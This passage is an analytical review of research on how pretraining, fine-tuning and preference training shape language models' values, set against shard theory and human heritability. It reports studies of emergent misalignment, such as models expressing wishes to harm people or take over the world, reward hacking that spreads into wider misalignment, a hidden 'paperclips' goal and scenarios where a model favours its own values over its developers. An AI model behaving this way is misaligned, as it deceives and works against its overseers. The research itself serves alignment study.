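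Genes could influence people's views through the reward system. Steven Byrnes, whose account of the brain strongly influenced shard theory, gave the example of a girl whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her. She might never meet such ideas in a sheltered childhood. As an adult she reads more and meets more people, so she is more likely to find and adopt them. Her genes then have a greater effect on her politics at 40 than at 10, even though she learned all her political views. This would explain why heritability can rise with age.

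Genes can also affect which experiences people have. Suppose that experience completely determined people's values, and that genes accounted for 49% of the differences in experience because people with different genes sought out different friends and activities. A twin study would then find that values were 49% heritable. One commenter argued that if genes influence environments and environments influence values, then values are heritable. Another gave the example of playing basketball, which probably runs in families because height does.

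Twin studies can also count some effects of the home as genetic. In *Astral Codex Ten's Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, Sasha Gusev, a critic of twin studies, points out that their heritability estimates include interactions between genes and the shared environment. If some children's genes make them more receptive to a religious upbringing, identical twins in a religious home will tend to respond alike, and fraternal twins will differ more often. The formula attributes this to genes, although the effect would disappear without the religious home. Results from the twins reared apart suggest that such interactions do not account for all of the estimated heritability, since growing up in different homes did not make those twins much less alike.

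Heritability also depends on the population. Most twin studies take place within one culture, and a change that affects everyone in that culture could shift their values without changing the differences between them. A child adopted by a family in another country will usually learn the family's language and may well take up its religion, regardless of her genes.

High heritability therefore doesn't refute the claim that values come from experience. But a theory compatible with almost any level of heritability gets little support from twin studies. The weak effect of the shared family is a bigger problem for thesis 7, the claim that people can reliably shape an agent's final values through its rewards. Parents choose many of their children's rewards, and within the range of ordinary homes their choices seem to make little lasting difference. Byrnes offered a reasonable explanation, that parents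 have no direct access to a child's reward system and cannot read her thoughts to decide when to reward them. Developers control an AI's rewards much more directly, so if he is right, ordinary upbringing is a poor guide to how well they could shape its values.

### Shared values from different lives

People with very different pasts share many values. Nearly everyone wants friends and fears serious injury, whether they grew up in a fishing village or a large city. If values depended strongly on the details of each person's history, this agreement would be surprising.

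Shard theorists can explain the values people have in common by what their reinforcement histories share. People have similar innate rewards, learn in similar ways, and meet many of the same situations. Almost every child finds that food relieves hunger and that other people can provide comfort, so almost all should develop shards for food and company. Miller made a related point in his exchange with Pope and Turner, crediting the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby with the idea that the genome can leave out information that the environment reliably supplies. Genes need not encode how solid objects behave, for instance, because every child will encounter some.

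Some shared values may arise without similar histories. One commenter argued that people fear death once they learn about it because death would leave them unable to do anything. A person who wants to raise children and a person who wants to climb mountains both have this reason to stay alive, even if they acquired their goals in different ways.

These explanations fit Pope's milder history account, but they are harder to reconcile with the strong path dependence of thesis 6. Children meet friendship, illness and danger in many different orders, and if early differences routinely made their values diverge, adults should agree less than they do. However, some experiences come in the same order for everyone. Every child is fed and held long before she can talk, and the rewards of sex become important only at puberty. Because nobody grows up in the reverse order, we can't tell how much this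 shared order contributes to human agreement.

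## Whether early training fixes the values of language models

Nearly all language models go through the same training stages in the same order. Developers could change that order, which is impossible with children, but they rarely do because a full training run is expensive. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments that change one stage and keep the others the same.

### The stages of training

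Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The network learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Each update makes the token that came next more likely, and the network receives no reward. Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter period of training on higher-quality text.

Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers where a person or another model has marked one as better. Finally, many developers use reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where an automatic check of the result determines the reward.

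"Early" could mean the first part of pretraining, all of pretraining, or the fine-tuning that comes before reinforcement learning. The definition matters for shard theory because most of a language model's learning comes before any reward. In one typical experiment, a model was trained on 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion during supervised fine-tuning.

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text that other people wrote, so learning to continue a villain's speech need not give the model the villain's values. This is a difficulty for extending shard theory to pretraining by treating every correct prediction as a rewarded action.

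### The persona selection model

Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, gave an account of how such a predictor comes to behave as if it had values. They did not claim the idea was new. To predict the next line of a story, a network has to model what the characters believe and want. Pretraining therefore gives it many characters, or personas, drawn from real people, fiction and descriptions of AI systems. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes when somebody talks to it.

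The formal version of *The Persona Selection Model* treats pretraining as the source of a probability distribution over personas and each later training episode as evidence about which one the Assistant is. If the model is trained to give answer y to request x, the weight of each persona c changes roughly according to Bayes' rule:

new weight of c ∝ old weight of c × P(y | x, c)

Suppose the Assistant starts out as well-meaning with probability 98% and malicious with probability 2%. A well-meaning programmer leaves a security hole in a piece of code 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one training example of insecure code, the two personas are about equally likely. A second example raises the probability of the malicious persona to 98%.

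Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave much more widely. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code have expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. In a more harmless case, a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were in the nineteenth century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states.

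Some goals also seem to come directly from what a model learned in pretraining. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model completed the phrase with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this goal. They also cite research on the internals of OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which the feature that most strongly controls emergent misalignment is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

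Like the prior account, the persona selection model posits a prior that training narrows down. In its strict form, it predicts that the order of post-training episodes makes no difference, because multiplying the weights gives the same result in any order. But defenders of the prior account need a prior that exists before training starts. The persona selection model's prior over characters comes from the text the network was trained on, so different text would produce a different prior.

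This account also differs somewhat from a reinforcement-history account. The model's past matters a great deal, but much of the relevant past is text it was trained on. Shard theorists would have to explain a preference for paperclips by something the model had been rewarded for doing, and it may not have been rewarded for anything that would explain it.

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant's character explains everything. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a person flips a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. Asked to predict how the coin landed, the model gave a probability of 88% to the side that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Over many such texts, the post-trained model favoured the outcome it preferred, whereas the pretrained version mostly gave the two sides about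 equal chances. Post-training had therefore also changed how the model predicted text outside the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues also expect that much longer post-training could create goals that belong to no character, as happens when a network learns chess from reward alone. However, they did not notice their character-based account becoming less useful in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

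### Adding documents about AI to pretraining

If the Assistant's character depends on the text about AI that the network was trained on, developers should be able to change it by changing that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by comparing four models with 6.9 billion weights each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

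The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with a choice between two actions, such as making a successor loyal to its developers or to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the scenarios. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
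|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When the system prompt specified a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the first set of scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AI. The later training was the same for both models, so the remaining difference came from their earlier training.

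The effect survived post-training, but that post-training was fairly mild. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests, so they did little to counter a tendency towards deception or seeking power, and it included no reinforcement learning on tasks. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, which was too much for Tice and colleagues to repeat the runs with other random seeds. The choice of seed probably doesn't account for a gap of 25 points, but it may account for some of the smaller differences in the table.

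In one result, however, the model trained on text about misaligned AI behaved better after post-training than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to identify and suppress in post-training. If so, early training had a lasting effect, but the opposite of the one it appeared to have before post-training. Developers who examined the model at that stage would have predicted the wrong result, which is a problem for thesis 7, the claim that people can reliably steer an agent's values.

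The researchers also varied when the synthetic documents appeared. Some models trained on them only during midtraining, the last 9% or so of the process, while others trained on the same mix in an additional stage at the end. Before post-training, the documents changed the models' choices most when they came late. After post-training, models that had trained on documents about aligned AI throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time. The rate was 15.2% for models that had trained on such documents only at the end, with about a tenth as much synthetic text.

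So the documents did not have to come early to work. The comparison between midtraining and the final stage comes close to testing whether order matters, since both groups of models trained on the same documents at different times. It suggests that recent training has more influence than early training, at least before post-training. But the models with the final stage also trained on an extra billion tokens, and the direction of the effect might change if a long stretch of ordinary text followed both stages.

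Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* describes a similar experiment on a much larger model, Gemini 3 Flash. Researchers midtrained the model on documents saying that Gemini has certain traits, then fine-tuned it on conversations that demonstrated those traits. They found that the conversations effectively gave the model traits that held up in unfamiliar situations. This too suggests that developers can install a trait well after most of pretraining is over.

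### Whether fine-tuned models spring back

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that pretraining still influences a model even when fine-tuning appears to have changed it. They call this elasticity and compare a fine-tuned model to a stretched spring, which returns to its old shape when disturbed.

In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a copy after each part. For every pair of copies, they then trained each copy on answers written by the other. Training a later copy back towards an earlier one gave a lower training error than training the earlier copy forward in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets and three models. In one comparison using the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the error was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward. Other gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 and 0.1721.

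Ji and colleagues conclude that models resist alignment. Their results are impressively consistent, but answers from the earlier copy might be easier for any model to predict. Scoring both sets of answers with a third model would test this.

Their second experiment is closer to the question about values. They trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but they deteriorated faster after a small amount of unsafe training and ended up less safe than the others. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

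This is strong evidence that a few hundred examples can undo the effect of thousands. It is weaker evidence that the models were returning to what they had learned in pretraining, because the last examples directly taught the behaviour the researchers then observed. A better test would train the safe model further on data that favoured neither safe nor unsafe answers, then check whether it still moved towards its pretrained behaviour.

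Ji and colleagues also offer a theorem that treats a model as a program for compressing its training data. They show that a small amount of new data worsens the compression of each older dataset at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large as the alignment set, the model's fit to the alignment set deteriorates about 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining set.

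The theorem does not depend on which dataset came first. It assumes that the model learns the average of all its data, weighted by volume:

p = (p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + p₃n₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the sizes of the pretraining, alignment and new datasets, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of some piece of text in each. A model trained on the alignment data first would have the same average. On this theory, the effects of pretraining persist because the pretraining dataset is so large, not because it comes first.

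The average also cannot be the whole explanation. If 10% of a million pretraining documents and all of 10,000 alignment documents are polite, the average across both sets is about 11%. Real fine-tuning has a far greater effect than that, so recent data must have more influence than their volume alone would give them. An experimenter would have to reverse the stages or mix them to separate the effect of volume from that of order. Ji and colleagues did neither, and they say cost prevented them from testing elasticity across the full course of pretraining and alignment.

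### Fine-tuning and preference training

Within post-training, supervised fine-tuning seems to influence a model's expressed opinions more than the preference training that follows. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues tracked the opinions expressed by four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At many points during post-training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. A separate language model judged whether the answers supported the topic, opposed it or were neutral.

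The researchers fine-tuned the models on one of two popular datasets. In WildChat, which consists of real conversations with an older chatbot, 72% of the relevant answers were neutral. In Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and responses, 67% were supportive. The models' answers soon shifted in the same directions. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and that probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training it on Alpaca raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and barely changed the probability of a neutral one.

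Preference training on two standard datasets then made less difference. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, and most were 0.2 or less. That description slightly understates them, since one method, SimPO, raised supportive answers about climate change by 0.27.

The small changes might mean that fine-tuning had fixed the models' values, or that preference training contained little that would change them. Bhatia and colleagues found that the better and worse answers in the standard datasets expressed much the same values and differed mostly in style. They then built a dataset of 9,453 questions, each with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it, and trained models to prefer one side.

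The result depended on the algorithm. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of answers, raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were preferred. When the opposing answers were preferred, it moved the model only partway towards opposition, which did not become the model's main position. SimPO raised support by 0.15. PPO, the policy gradient method that Brown and Young used for their mazes, produced almost no change in either direction.

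PPO's failure to move the model has a simple cause. For language models, developers usually add a penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty is

π(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · e^(r/β)

where π_SFT is the fine-tuned model, r is the reward for answer y, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the fine-tuned model opposes a proposal 5% of the time and supports it the other 95%, and that opposing it now earns 1 more unit of reward. With β at 0.5, the best policy opposes it 28% of the time. With β at 0.2, it does so 89% of the time. Bhatia and colleagues likewise found larger changes when they weakened the penalty.

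An early value can thus survive because the developers wrote it into the objective of the next stage. This makes the network's values depend on its history, but the developers chose that dependence and can remove it. Such survival does not show that networks keep early values on their own.

The comparison between WildChat and Alpaca measures the effect of changing an early stage of post-training, which itself comes after pretraining. The main experiments always put fine-tuning before preference training and never mix the two, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning has more influence because it comes first or because imitating an answer has a stronger effect than choosing between two similar ones.

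Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update from 2026, suggests the same for much larger models. Researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the finished products, which had also been through reinforcement learning and other stages. The two versions of each model scored about the same on moral dilemmas, harmful requests, and a programming task where they could cheat. The researchers had not expected this, and they warned against assuming it holds for other model families.

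This answers one of the questions Hebbar and Hubinger used to define path dependence, since the final model could be predicted well from the model after fine-tuning. But as with Brown and Young's blue diamonds, the later stages may never have opposed what the earlier ones taught. A long final stage that rewarded the opposite behaviour would be a harder test.

It is also unclear which part of the fine-tuning data is responsible. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the data often works surprisingly poorly. Developers who know which stage a trait comes from may still not know how to remove it.

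### Misalignment that spreads from cheating

Emergent misalignment is some of the best evidence that late training can override earlier training. The models in these experiments have usually finished both pretraining and post-training, and training on a small, narrow dataset then changes how they behave on unrelated questions. Tice and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining. The documents affected how the models behaved after ordinary post-training, but did not protect them from later training toward different behavior.

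The narrow misbehaviour can be reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on its task. In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also became misaligned more widely. Tice and colleagues cite this work as a demonstration that the problem can arise in realistic post-training. According to the persona selection model, rewarding cheating reinforces it and is also evidence that the Assistant is the kind of character who cheats.

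That differs from the simplest version of shard theory, in which rewarding a trick would produce a shard for that trick in similar situations. A shard theorist could reply that the computation behind the cheating was something more general, such as disregard for what the user wants. This is plausible, but it would fit almost any pattern in how the behavior spread.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can reduce the spread without removing the bad behaviour from the training data. With inoculation prompting, they train the model with an instruction to misbehave and leave the instruction out afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first showed this with a harmless example. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained normally picked up both habits. When the training examples began with an instruction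 to always speak Spanish, the model later answered in English, though still often in capitals.

Tan and colleagues then tried three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: one of insecure code, one of reward hacking, and one of only odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the wider misalignment in all three, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

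Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, not to bully. In the two-persona example, suppose the instruction asks for insecure code, and a well-meaning programmer and a malicious one would each comply 90% of the time. The training example then favours neither persona, so the probability of the malicious one stays at 2%.

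Tan and colleagues give a more mechanical explanation. As in the experiment with perfect labels, training on a response changes the model only slightly if the response was already likely. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 1% to 95%, the push towards Spanish, which is proportional to 1 minus that probability, falls to about a twentieth. The two explanations are compatible, since a persona that fits the instruction also makes the response likely.

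Both imply that the instruction has to bring out the unwanted trait. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the flaw in the code failed to prevent misalignment, which supports this. A separate paper with the same main title, Wichers and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the more strongly an instruction elicits a trait before training, the better it suppresses the trait afterwards. The need to elicit the trait also limits the method in practice. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its instructions often failed to elicit harmful behaviour, perhaps because the untrained model refused. The paper had to try ten rewordings of one instruction to find a better one, which told the model to play a villainous adviser.

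Inoculation does not remove the trait entirely. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment, even though this instruction had not appeared in training. The behaviour had become tied to a context, much as shard theory says shards are.

These experiments show that the effect of a training example depends on its context. They don't show that the order of examples matters, because only the instructions differed. The result is consistent with shard theory, which holds that reward strengthens whatever computation was active at the time, and with the prior account, which treats the instruction as part of the data. Most of this work also trains models to imitate fixed answers, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a model discovers how to cheat by itself and is rewarded for it.

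One of Tan and colleagues' experiments bears on early training. They first taught a small Qwen model to answer in capitals when told that it was Alice and in Spanish when told that it was Bob. In a second stage, they used instructions that relied on these associations to inoculate the model against one of the two habits. The instructions worked only on a model that had been through the first stage. Earlier training had therefore changed what the model learned from the same later examples, in a direction that the researchers could predict. However, the first stage taught the model what two names meant, and the experiment did not test whether an early preference would influence later learning in the same way.
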